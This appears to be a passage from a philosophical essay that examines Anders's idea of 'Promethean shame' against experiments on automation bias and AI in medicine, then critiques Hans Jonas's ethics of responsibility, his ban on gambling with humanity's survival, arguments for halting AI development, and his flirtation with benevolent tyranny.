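People often accept a machine's answer when they could easily have checked it. Anders thought part of the reason was shame. In his view, people feel inferior to the things they make and wish to be more like them. He called this feeling *Promethean shame*, after Prometheus, the Titan of Greek myth who stole fire for humanity.

Anders dated the idea of Promethean shame to 11 March 1942, when he visited a technical exhibition in California with a companion he called T. Whenever one of the more complicated machines started up, T. lowered his eyes and fell silent. He also hid his hands behind his back, as if he were ashamed to have brought such clumsy, outdated tools beside such refined machines. Anders began watching T. instead of the machines. T. did not speak again until long after they had left.

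Anders decided that T. was ashamed of having been born. Engineers had worked out every detail of the machines in advance, while T. owed his existence to the old, uncalculated process of conception and birth. Unlike the self-made man of the nineteenth century, who was proud to owe everything to himself, T. wanted to be a product because he thought products were better than people. Anders imagined a modern Prometheus looking at his own machines and asking, "Who am I, anyway?"

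When Anders read these diary entries to other people, they objected that nobody could be ashamed of machines that humans had made, and that pride would be more natural. Anders answered that hardly anyone had made them. A few inventors understood the machines, each factory worker contributed a fragment, and everyone else saw them as goods in a shop window. A man who sees a computer at work for the first time, he wrote, mutters "My God, what it can do!" rather than boasting about what people can build. Some listeners thought T. was only one more example of modern society turning people into things, but Anders disagreed because T. was ashamed of *not* being a thing.

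Others said they had never seen anyone behave like T. Anders replied that shame hides itself, sometimes behind a show of indifference or impudence. This may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to test, since visitors who go quiet and visitors who shrug would both count as ashamed. Anders does not report asking T. what was wrong, and T. may just have been bored.

### The wish to be a product

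Anders connected this shame with the widest gap he described, between the device and the human body. He took seriously an American air force instructor's remark to his cadets that a human being was a "faulty construction" for their work. Anders argued that engineers keep redesigning their machines, but a man who builds rockets has almost the same body as a cave dweller. In his view, machines had become free and adaptable, and people were now too rigid and held them back.

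Anders saw "human engineering" as an attempt to escape this shame. Researchers put people in freezing rooms, low-pressure chambers and centrifuges to find the limits of what they could bear, trained them until they could bear it more easily, and then raised the demand. Anders compared these tests to the ordeals by which some societies admit the young to adulthood, with machines in the place of the adults. But pilots have a simpler reason to sit in a centrifuge, since a pilot who faints in a tight turn will probably die.

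To prove that the feeling was shame, Anders described a visit to a dying man in a Californian hospital. The man complained that doctors could not preserve people like fruit and kept no "spare men" to replace them, as one replaces a light bulb. He ended by asking, "Isn't it a shame?" In English, though, this usually means "Isn't it a pity?", so the man may have been expressing regret about dying rather than shame. Anders also believed that people took so many photographs of themselves because the copies gave them a small share in the immortality of mass-produced goods, but he admitted it would be an exaggeration to say that everyone wanted to exist in several copies.

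### Can a person be ashamed before a machine?

Anders thought the most serious objection was that people feel shame only when seen by someone whose judgement they fear, and machines have no eyes. He stated it in section 11 of his essay and answered it in the following sections.

Anders's answer depends on his account of shame, in which a person is ashamed when he finds that he is something he can neither accept nor stop being. He thought that a man with a hunched back is ashamed *because* he can do nothing about it, although moralists tell the man that he has nothing to be ashamed of, since he did not choose it. In the same way, T. could do nothing about having been born.

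Anders claimed that people feel looked at by things until they start to theorise. He did not claim that machines can see. Readers don't object when a poet writes that the moon looks down kindly, and it is hard to remember that the mirror in the hall has never seen anyone. He also thought that the shame comes first, and that people feel seen by something superior because they are ashamed before it.

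This makes it believable that someone could feel ashamed in front of a machine, but it gives no reason to think that shame makes people obey one. Other people are usually watching too. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo in March 2016, he apologised to the public for his play. On retiring in 2019, he explained that even if he became the best player again, there was an opponent nobody could beat. He seems to have felt something like what Anders described, but his apology was to other people, and he responded by giving up the professional game.

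Anders conceded that shame does not really break out in people who merely look at machines, as T. did. His better example is a worker on an assembly line, who has to concentrate hard to become automatic. While he keeps up, he hardly notices himself. Then he misses a movement, the belt carries the part away, and he is left looking at his clumsy hands. Anders had worked in a factory, and this is a convincing account of a bad moment at work. But the worker also has a foreman and may lose his job, so it is hard to say how much of his shame is shame before the machine.

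### General MacArthur and the electric brain

Anders chose Douglas MacArthur, the American general who commanded the United Nations forces in the Korean War, as his example of a famous person publicly humiliated by a machine. In Anders's account, MacArthur proposed measures that could have started a third world war, and the decision was taken from him and given to an "electric brain". Its operators gave it figures on the American and enemy economies but left out anything they could not quantify, such as whether the war would be just. Within seconds the machine rejected the war as a losing business. Anders was glad of the answer but called the episode the most momentous defeat humanity had ever inflicted on itself, because people had asked a thing to decide on their survival.

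There is no good evidence that this happened. MacArthur wanted to bomb China, blockade its coast and use Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan, and President Truman and his advisers feared that this would bring the Soviet Union into the war. On 24 March 1951, while Truman was preparing to propose a ceasefire, MacArthur publicly threatened China with a wider war. On 5 April the Republican leader in the House of Representatives read out a letter in which MacArthur criticised the policy of limiting the war. Truman consulted his secretaries of state and defence and the heads of the armed services, and dismissed MacArthur on 11 April.

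Two Senate committees held hearings on the dismissal that May and June. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told them that MacArthur's strategy would involve the country in "the wrong war". Other witnesses argued about Soviet intentions, America's allies and the president's authority over his generals. Military censors cut some of the testimony from the published record. The historian H. W. Brands describes the missing passages as evidence of how weak American forces were. The familiar accounts of the dismissal don't mention a computer.

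The state of computing in 1951 makes the story even less likely. The historian Paul Edwards writes in *Eindämmung* that almost all computers built before 1952 were prototypes with serious limitations. The air force was already interested in using computers to plan supplies, so perhaps somebody ran a calculation about a wider war and this led to a rumour. That is only a guess, and even if it is right, consulting a calculation is very different from letting a machine overrule a general.

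The end of Anders's story is closer to the truth. In 1952 MacArthur became chairman of Remington Rand, which made office machines and sold the UNIVAC, one of the first commercial computers. Anders suggested that MacArthur took the job to get revenge on the machines by ruling over them, but warned that this might be "philosophy fiction". A less dramatic explanation is that the company liked to hire famous generals. In 1948 it had hired Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project.

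In a better-documented case, people rejected a forecast from a computer made by MacArthur's new company. On election night in November 1952, the television network CBS used the computer, a UNIVAC, to forecast the result. With only a small part of the vote counted, it predicted a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower, with 438 electoral votes. The people in charge thought this absurd, so they held the forecast back and adjusted the program until it predicted a closer race. Eisenhower won 442 electoral votes.

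### Electronic oracles

In his 1956 essay on the hydrogen bomb, Anders gave a different reason for deferring to machines. He wrote that people had transferred their bad conscience to "moral machines, electronic oracles". Responsibility had become a mere response, and what one ought to do was "merely the correct chess move". He thought nobody would dare to mistrust the machine's solution, because doing so would call the whole mechanised way of life into question.

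An official who uses a machine like this need not be ashamed of himself. He may think the machine is stupid and still be relieved that he can blame it when things go wrong. Anders treated shame and relief as parts of the same surrender, but shame should make a person hide, while an official who wants to avoid blame should make sure everyone knows the computer decided.

The American military soon built something closer to these oracles. SAGE was an air-defence network whose first unit went into service in 1958. Its computers tracked aircraft and guided fighters towards intruders. According to Edwards, the fighters flew themselves close to the target unless the pilot overrode the controls. *Life* magazine had assured its readers in 1957 that the men at the screens would keep their minds free to decide when and where to fight. People therefore kept the decision that Anders thought they had given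 up in Korea, but an officer who knew the enemy only as a dot on a computer's screen depended on that computer for nearly all the information he used to decide.

### What people do when the machine is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

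In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how readily people follow a chatbot's bad advice. They gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants worked alone. The rest could ask a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the tempting wrong answer on randomly chosen puzzles.

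People who worked alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time.

The last figure exaggerates their deference, because many of them would have reached the chatbot's wrong answer without help. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the damage, though it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, which they consulted only about half the time.

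The chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers to 77.0%, compared with 65.3% among people who worked alone, even though about half its advice was wrong. This doesn't look like T.'s mood at the exhibition, but a person might be sure of an answer because a machine gave it and still have a low opinion of himself.

In another of their experiments, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, though they still followed the bad advice more than half the time. A 20-cent payment could easily persuade someone to check an answer, but it is hard to see how it could relieve their shame at having been born. The feedback may have mattered more than the money, since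 it showed people that the chatbot made mistakes, but Shaw and Nave introduced the two together, so we can't separate their effects.

### Trust, convenience and blame

Some reliance on machines is justified. A mathematician who believes a computer-checked proof and a traveller who follows a navigation app that has been right for years both have good reasons. Shaw and Nave's participants had some reason to trust a chatbot that normally solves puzzles like these, and in the first experiment they had no warning that somebody had tampered with it. Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

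Convenience also affects deference. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. The experimenters varied the effort but not the attitudes, so the evidence for a causal effect is stronger for effort than for attitudes.

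Divided attention is another possible explanation, and it doesn't depend on how people feel about machines. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review in which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed much automation bias to it. Someone with several tasks checks the machine less because she is busy with the others.

Feeling inferior may still play a part in deference. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper about pathologists, cites a 1992 study by John Lee and Neville Moray, who found that people tend to follow an automatic system when they trust it more than they trust themselves. This is the closest these experiments come to what Anders described, but it isn't shame. Most people think a calculator is better than they are at long division, and it doesn't bother them.

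Specialists also seem harder to mislead than people doing puzzles. Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate how much of a tissue sample was tumour, first alone and then with AI. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Committing to their own answer first probably helped, since *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely on AI less when they have to decide before they see its recommendation.

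Many people do the opposite and ignore machines that are better than they are. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this *algorithm aversion* in 2015. They had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and human ones. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even though it was more accurate. People seem to forgive a human forecaster more easily. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or not at all. These participants trusted AI less than the others did and enjoyed hard thinking more.

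Aversion to machines is hard for Anders to explain, because people who regarded machines as beings of a higher rank should be slow to condemn them for a mistake. He could reply that ashamed people avoid whatever shames them, as Lee Sedol did. But then shame would explain obeying machines, avoiding them and, in MacArthur's case, trying to rule over them, so we couldn't use it to predict what a person will do.

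Blame is easier to study, because experimenters can change who has to answer for a mistake. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. 50% sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, compared with 73% when the AI had spotted it. This gives radiologists a motive to defer to the AI, since overruling it carries a legal risk that they can avoid by agreeing, but the experiment did not test whether they actually defer.

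Responsibility can also make people more careful. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that students using an automatic aid made fewer errors when they had to account for their accuracy. So the fear of blame encourages deference mainly when people can use the machine as an excuse. That fear can't explain much of what Shaw and Nave saw, because nobody was going to blame their participants for getting a puzzle wrong.

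### Losing skill and finding cancers

Deference may also weaken people's ability to manage without the machine. In a 2025 study of bowel examinations (colonoscopies), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had begun to use AI to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI arrived, but in 22.4% of those they examined without AI in the three months after.

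Shaw and Nave cite the study as evidence that repeated deference can erode expertise. That is plausible, but the study did not measure how often the doctors deferred, and it was not a randomised trial. The centres also performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may have differed too. If the doctors did lose skill, lack of practice would be enough to explain it, because a doctor who waits for a box to appear on the screen searches less carefully, whether or not she feels inferior to the machine.

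Students have a similar problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI cut the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. It contrasts generative AI with calculators, spreadsheets and search engines, which saved time without such a loss. A student using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, but a chatbot can make that decision too.

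But relying on AI can also save lives. In January 2026, Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, as is usual. In the other, AI scored each scan for risk, and one radiologist read most of them, while two read those with the highest scores. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and did not increase false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results had shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

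In this trial, people relied on the AI to decide which scans needed a second reader, but radiologists still decided whom to call back. This helped the women whose cancers the radiologists would otherwise have missed, though Anders might have seen it as another surrender of human judgement. The trial did not test whether those radiologists would do worse if the AI were switched off, so it does not contradict the Polish study. A hospital could use AI to find more cancers and still have its radiologists read some scans without it to keep in practice.

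### Where is the shame?

None of these experiments measured shame. Shaw and Nave asked about trust in AI, enjoyment of thinking and reasoning ability, and the other studies varied effort, feedback or responsibility. The studies provide good evidence that convenience affects deference and fairly good evidence that trust does. Researchers can distinguish justified trust from excessive trust only if they know how reliable the machine is and what its users were told, which they can arrange in an experiment but often not in a hospital. Shame might still contribute to deference, but the results can be explained without it.

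Shame could explain some findings, but we would need other evidence to show that it does. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports in its title that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. Perhaps they are ashamed to look ignorant beside a machine that always has an answer. But reading a plausible answer also gives them less reason to think they don't know.

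To test this explanation directly, experimenters could let a machine beat some people at a task and not others, ask them all afterwards how ashamed they felt, and then see who followed the machine's bad advice on a different task. They would also need to vary whether anyone was watching. If people who lost in private felt more ashamed and then deferred more, even though they trusted the machine no more than the others did, Anders would have some support.

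There is better evidence of shame about *using* AI. In 2025 Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll reported experiments with more than 4,000 people, who expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI at work, and were less willing to tell their managers about it. They were largely right, since other participants did judge AI users more harshly. Anders might have compared a worker who hides the machine's help with the women he described, who would not go out until make-up had given their faces and nails the finish of a manufactured object. But those women wanted to look manufactured, while the worker wants her manager to believe that a person wrote the report.

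## Why did Jonas give the bad forecast priority?

Anders complained that people did not fear the bomb even though they knew what it would do. Jonas worried more about technologies whose effects nobody knows yet. When such a technology might end in disaster, he thought people should act on the bad forecast rather than the good one, even if the evidence for both is equally strong. This rule is easier to defend than some of the steps in the long argument that led him to it.

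Jonas began from his claim that older moral systems dealt only with neighbours and contemporaries, and added that they required little knowledge. If a man breaks a promise to his neighbour, both of them soon see the result. Kant therefore thought that people needed no science or philosophy to know how to be honest and good. According to Jonas, people also did not hold anyone responsible for the distant, unintended effects of a well-meant, carefully considered act.

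Because modern technology reaches so much further than earlier technology, Jonas thought people had a duty to find out what it would do. But they could never fully meet this duty, since they learn how to make a thing before they learn its long-term effects.

Jonas argued that when people can't foresee the ultimate effects of what they are doing, their ignorance is itself a reason for restraint. The CFCs once used in refrigerators are a good example of a technology with unforeseen effects. Engineers developed them in the late 1920s to replace poisonous or flammable refrigerants, and the new gases were much safer in a kitchen. No engineer could have known then that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the ozone layer is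 slowly recovering, so people sometimes do learn in time, but Jonas didn't want to count on that.

Many of those who would suffer are not yet born. They can't vote or complain, and as Jonas put it, "the non-existent has no lobby". Kant tested a principle by asking whether everyone could follow it without contradiction, but that test doesn't protect future people either. Lying fails it, because if everyone lied, nobody would believe anyone. But a generation could use up the earth and leave no successors without contradicting itself.

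Jonas meant his imperative to protect these people. Besides the wording about "the permanence of genuine human life", he gave three others. In one, he forbids people to destroy the future possibility of such life. The simplest is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". In the last, he asks people to include humanity's "future wholeness" among their aims when they make choices.

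### The parent and the child

Jonas needed an example of a duty to someone who can give nothing back, and he chose parents' duty to their children. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his description of parents' one-way care for a helpless child as "the archetype of all responsible action". A baby has made no agreement with its parents, but they would still do a terrible wrong if they left it out in the snow. In the German edition of his book, Jonas gives the general principle that control over another person's welfare brings an obligation, whether that control came by circumstance or by agreement. People today control what kind of climate their descendants will live in, so they have some responsibility for it.

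Burckhart (2012) objects that responsibility can't be part of human biology, because it presupposes someone who could have acted otherwise and can give reasons. A blackbird feeds its chicks without being responsible for them in this sense. Jonas could accept this and still say that parenthood is where people learn what responsibility is.

A worse problem with the example is that the baby already exists. Parents must feed a child they have, but few people think a couple does wrong by having no children. Jonas's imperative also requires that there *be* people in the future, and the duty to care for an infant doesn't establish that.

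### From purpose to duty

In 1972 Jonas admitted that he was stuck. He found it persuasive that there should always be a world with people in it, but "undemonstrable". Modern science had taught people to see nature as having no value in itself, and he did not know where else a rule could come from. Seven years later he thought he had an answer. Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, grounds ethics in metaphysics instead of religion, in roughly these steps:

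1. People have purposes, and these affect what they do.
2. People evolved gradually from simpler organisms, so purpose did not suddenly appear with them. Even the simplest organism has to keep taking in matter to stay alive, and Jonas saw the beginnings of purpose there.
3. The capacity to have purposes is good in itself, so a world that contains it is better than one that doesn't.
4. Human beings can take responsibility for what is good, and the first thing they are responsible for is that this capacity should survive.
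5. Humanity therefore has a duty to continue, whether or not its record deserves it.

David Hume complained that moralists moved from claims about what *is* to claims about what *ought* to be without explaining how. Jonas seems to do this in the third step. Tuberculosis bacteria "strive" to stay alive, but a doctor who kills billions of them with antibiotics has done nothing wrong.

Jonas replied that science may be an incomplete account of nature, and that the assumption that nature contains no values was a modern dogma. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) explains that he also called the third step an axiom. This largely answers Hume, because Jonas then has a value among his premises and is not deriving an "ought" from an "is". But a reader who doubts the axiom can reject it.

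Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, points out that Jonas called one of his axioms an *argumentum ad hominem*. Dinneen takes this to mean a way of presenting an argument to an audience, not a fallacy. Such an argument might start from something the audience already accepts. For example, someone who argues that all purposes are worthless is pursuing a purpose by arguing. That might embarrass him, but it only shows that he values one purpose, not that the universe would be worse without purposes.

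Even if the axiom is true, it doesn't establish Jonas's conclusion. Whales and crows have purposes too, and might have more room to pursue them without us. His argument therefore depends on the fourth step, but a duty does not usually require that somebody always exist to carry it out. Firefighters have a duty to put out fires, but if fires stopped for ever, nobody would have a duty to keep the fire brigade going.

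Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, also calls Jonas's proof "ultimately untenable" and offers a replacement. He argues that nobody can treat a moral principle as binding and be neutral about whether anyone will be left to follow it. The fire brigade example is a problem for this argument too. But Tiarsmith makes a better point about theories that say only what we owe to whoever comes after us. Under such a theory, a generation that had badly damaged the earth could escape its obligations by making the earth uninhabitable, because then there would be nobody to whom it owed anything. That is absurd, so these theories must leave something out.

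Jonas wanted to prove that there is a duty that binds even people who don't care about the future, but he did not succeed. The rest of his argument is still worth following because most people do care. They want their grandchildren to have good lives, and much of what they value, such as science or a city, makes more sense if others will carry it on.

### Fear as a way of finding out

A heuristic is a method of discovery, and Jonas's "heuristics of fear" is the idea that people can discover what they value by imagining its loss. Franzini Tibaldeo quotes his reason: "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want." Jonas asked in his 1972 lecture whether schools should give children drugs to make them willing to learn. The children might well get better marks. A mother who recoils from the idea may realise that she wanted her daughter to be curious, not just to do well in exams.

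Jonas's method gives people two duties, to work out the remote effects of a technology as well as they can and to let the thought of those effects move them. He had doubts about the second in 1972, when he thought that fear worked only for dangers close enough to hurt the people who felt it, and that perhaps only awe of the sacred, with its "unqualified veto", could protect the distant future. But he did not think ethics could still call on religion. By 1979 he was asking people to learn a kind of fear they do not feel naturally, on behalf of people they will never meet. This resembles the exercises Anders recommended, and has the same problem that such feelings soon fade. However, Jonas needed less from these feelings, since he wanted fear to guide decisions and did not ask for constant alarm.

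Fear can also mislead people about what matters. Before the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, many people feared that the technique would degrade human life. More than ten million people have since been born through it, and they are as human as anyone else. The mother's unease about the drugs is therefore a reason to think harder about them, but it doesn't settle the question.

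This is a particular problem for the word "genuine" in Jonas's imperative. Jonas wanted to protect what he called the essence of humanity as well as its survival, and he used fear to find out what that essence was. The Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch hoped that technology would abolish drudgery until people's work and hobbies were the same thing. Jonas thought people in that society would lose their dignity, because they would know that what they did "does not really matter". They might be too contented to object, but he wrote of such a case that "the absence of protest would then itself be the gravest accusation".

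Jonas drew this conclusion too quickly. A retired woman who sings in a choir could stay at home without doing much harm, and her life is no less human for that. His case would be stronger against a society in which contented people had lost all influence over what happened to them, as in the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Those people could no longer take responsibility for anything important, and Jonas most wanted to preserve the capacity for responsibility.

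### The forbidden wager

Almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Jonas did not think a father should stop driving his children to school because he might crash. But Jonas held that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole.

Jonas allowed an exception for smaller stakes. A person may sometimes risk everything that others have, for the sake of those others, if that is the only way to prevent the greatest evil. A statesman might risk his nation in a war because defeat would mean its destruction. But he may not take that risk to bring about the greatest good, and he may not use a weapon that could destroy humanity, even to save the nation. Jonas thought this excluded the great gambles of technology, because people take them to improve on what they already have, not to escape something unbearable.

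The ban is stricter than a rule based on expected value. Suppose a project has a 99% chance of producing a gain, G, and a 1% chance of killing everyone, counted as a loss, L. Its expected value is 0.99G − 0.01L, which is positive whenever G is greater than L/99. If L is 9,900 units, anyone who goes by expected value will approve the project for any gain above 100, but Jonas would refuse it however large the gain.

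Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, compares this with Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God. Pascal thought even a tiny chance of infinite happiness outweighed any finite loss. Jonas likewise thought the loss of humanity was potentially infinite, while the gains from technology were generally finite. Both arguments conclude with how to act, so a person can follow Jonas's rule and still expect everything to turn out well.

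Rendall illustrates this with an insurance policy, adapting an example from the economist Martin Weitzman. One adviser tells you that your house has a one in 10,000 chance of burning down this year, and another puts the chance at one in 1,000. You think there is a 60% chance that the first is right and a 40% chance that the second is. The policy costs $200 and would be worth $500,000 to you after a fire. If you believed only the first adviser, the policy would be worth $50 to you, and you wouldn't buy it. Taking both advisers into account, it is worth about $230, so you should buy it. The second adviser affects your decision more than the first, even though you trust him less.

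This is a good reason to give the bad forecast extra weight, but not absolute priority. If the premium rose to $300, you should stop buying the policy, whereas under Jonas's rule you would buy it at any price.

A better argument for his strictness is that people may face such gambles repeatedly. Each project in the example passes the expected-value test if its gain is above 100. But the chance that anyone is still alive falls to about 50% after 69 projects and 37% after 100. A society that wants to last for thousands of years can't keep accepting a 1% risk of extinction whenever the reward is good enough.

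### When refusing is dangerous too

So far, refusing the project has been safe. Suppose instead that the project is a vaccine made from a live, engineered virus. There is a 1% chance that the virus will mutate and kill everyone, but a pandemic already under way could also kill everyone if nobody uses the vaccine. Refusing the vaccine would therefore also gamble with humanity's existence.

If q is the risk of extinction from refusing, expected value favours the vaccine when 0.99G − 0.01L is greater than −qL. With L still at 9,900, the results are:

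| Extinction risk if we refuse | Expected value favours the vaccine when | Jonas's ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | G is above 100 | Forbids the vaccine |
| 0.5% | G is above 50 | Forbids both choices |
| 3% | there is any gain at all | Forbids both choices |

In the last row the vaccine is obviously the better choice, but the ban gives us no basis for choosing it. Jonas's exception for preventing the greatest evil doesn't help, because he did not extend it to gambles with humanity itself. Applying it here would also require us to compare 1% with 3%, and the ban was supposed to make such comparisons unnecessary.

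The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a more general version of this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He criticised the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved it will happen. Sunstein argued that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. If a regulator keeps a new drug off the market because it might have dangerous side effects, some patients will die of the disease it would have cured. People think the principle is a clear guide only because they notice one of these risks and overlook the other.

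Jonas never used the term "precautionary principle", but Dinneen writes that scholars generally credit him with laying its theoretical foundation. Bertrand (2019) reports a similar view from Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, who edited a book on Jonas. But Jonas can't have been the principle's only source, because West Germany's clean-air law of 1974 already required precautions against pollution.

Jonas's ban applies only to threats to humanity as a whole, so most of Sunstein's cases fall outside it. Jonas can let the regulator weigh side effects against deaths from the disease as usual. But he saw many threats to humanity, and Rendall notes that they included nuclear reactors as well as nuclear weapons. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, while it was still burning coal. Someone who thinks that both reactors and global warming could end humanity can't use the ban to choose between them.

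One repair is to ignore far-fetched dangers. Rendall takes an example from the philosopher Neil Manson, in which cuts in carbon emissions cause a depression, the depression brings militarists to power and they start a nuclear war. This could happen, but a drought could also lead to nuclear war. Rendall would restrict the ban to a few threats with a well-understood cause, such as nuclear war and extreme warming. In most other cases, he argues, we have no more reason to think acting is dangerous than to think refraining is. Jonas had already drawn a similar distinction between "well-grounded possibilities of disaster" and "mere fearful fantasies". The repair rules out Manson's example, but it doesn't help with the vaccine, where both dangers are real.

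A second repair would be to choose whichever option carries the lower risk of extinction and ignore the gains. We would then use the vaccine if refusing it carried a 3% risk, but not if refusing it carried a 0.5% risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a similar rule of thumb, to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. The repair keeps Jonas's refusal to trade humanity's survival for a benefit. Applied strictly, however, it would make a government ban air travel if the ban lowered the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. It therefore needs a threshold below which differences in risk count like any other harm.

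Rendall's solution is to treat extinction as an enormous but finite loss, so that probabilities matter again. He defends Jonas's ban as a practical rule, arguing that people would take such gambles too lightly if they calculated each one separately. Jonas called the priority of the bad forecast a "pragmatic rule", and reading the ban this way is probably the most sensible interpretation, but it gives up part of what he wanted. Someone who follows a rule because it usually gives the best results should break it when she is sure enough that it won't, whereas Jonas meant the ban to hold however large the gain.

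### Should AI development stop?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for *Time* he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt. He wrote that governments should shut down the largest computer clusters, limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model, track the sale of chips and, if necessary, destroy a rogue data centre from the air. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhuman AI under conditions similar to today's. He thought it could take at least thirty years to learn how to make such an AI safe.

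Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, defends Yudkowsky on Jonas's grounds. Henriques, a philosopher, admits that he isn't competent to defend the technical claims, but he thinks he doesn't need to, because Jonas's rule requires a pause if AI *might* destroy humanity. He adds that if the critics of AI are right and nobody stops, we and our children will die, whereas if the enthusiasts are right and the world stops anyway, we only pause technological development and competition for profit. He does not expect a halt, because companies and countries are racing one another.

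This is a fair application of Jonas, but it changes Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is the most likely result, and anyone who agrees with him can reject AI on expected value alone. Jonas's rule matters more to someone who puts the risk at 1% and would otherwise accept that risk for the sake of better medicine. That person still needs a reason to think the danger is well grounded. Henriques cites a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 10% chance that people would fail to stop future AI from causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey is some evidence that the fear isn't a fantasy, but expert opinion is weaker evidence than an explanation of how the disaster would happen.

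Henriques also makes a halt look safer than it is. People would die because medicines were delayed, but Jonas would accept those deaths, since they wouldn't threaten humanity as a whole. Enforcing a halt is a harder problem for him. Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. An air strike on a data centre in China or the United States could start the kind of war that Jonas feared, so his rule would forbid both the strike and the data centre.

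A peaceful halt might also leave humanity exposed to dangers that AI could help prevent, such as an engineered plague. Suppose that going ahead now carries a 1% risk of extinction, and that thirty years of safety research would cut this to 0.1%. If the dangers AI could have prevented carry a 0.01% risk each year, waiting adds about 0.3%, for a total of 0.4%, and the halt is safer. If they carry a 0.05% risk each year, waiting adds about 1.5%, for a total of 1.6%, and going ahead is safer. Yudkowsky thinks the risk of going ahead is far above 1%, which would make the halt safer in both cases. The case for a halt therefore depends on how dangerous AI is, which is the technical question Henriques hoped to avoid.

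## Does survival require authoritarian rule?

A worldwide halt to AI would need somebody to enforce it. Jonas faced the same problem with limits on consumption. He thought people in rich countries would have to live more simply and have fewer children for the sake of future generations, and he doubted that voters would agree. So in the political chapters of *The Imperative of Responsibility* he asked whether a dictatorship might do better.

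Jonas assumed that humanity was in an "apocalyptic situation" and heading for a universal catastrophe unless it changed course. In that situation, he thought, autocrats had an advantage because they could order unpopular measures without first winning consent. He saw further advantages in communist states' planned economies, which could in principle serve people's needs instead of profit, and in their ideology, which encouraged "a spirit of frugality, alien to capitalist society". The government he had in mind was a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights", not simply the Soviet Union. He discussed the faults of actual communist states and rejected the Marxist dream of technological plenty, but he thought a more sober Marxism would be the best framework for a tyranny if one became necessary.

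Jonas also thought such rulers might need a "noble lie" to make people enthusiastic about austerity. In Plato's *Republic*, the rulers tell citizens that a god mixed gold, silver or baser metals into them before birth, so that everyone will accept his place. Jonas's leaders might keep up the hope of utopia, which he considered false but useful, and where society could not be made equal, "it must look that way". He called mass deception a dangerous game, but thought it might eventually be all that politics had to offer. Then he wondered whether he was underestimating people. "Perhaps the grim truth can also inspire," he wrote, and he called this the better hope.

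### A threat or a recommendation?

Critics call this *eco-authoritarianism*, the view that only an undemocratic government can protect the environment. *Hans Jonas' Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization* argues that Jonas's ethics leads to a defence of total government control. Kerry Whiteside, whom Dinneen quotes, thinks the conclusion follows from Jonas's premises, because if most people can't understand the science and won't limit themselves voluntarily, someone else has to limit them. Whiteside also accuses Jonas of comparing real democracies with an idealised communism.

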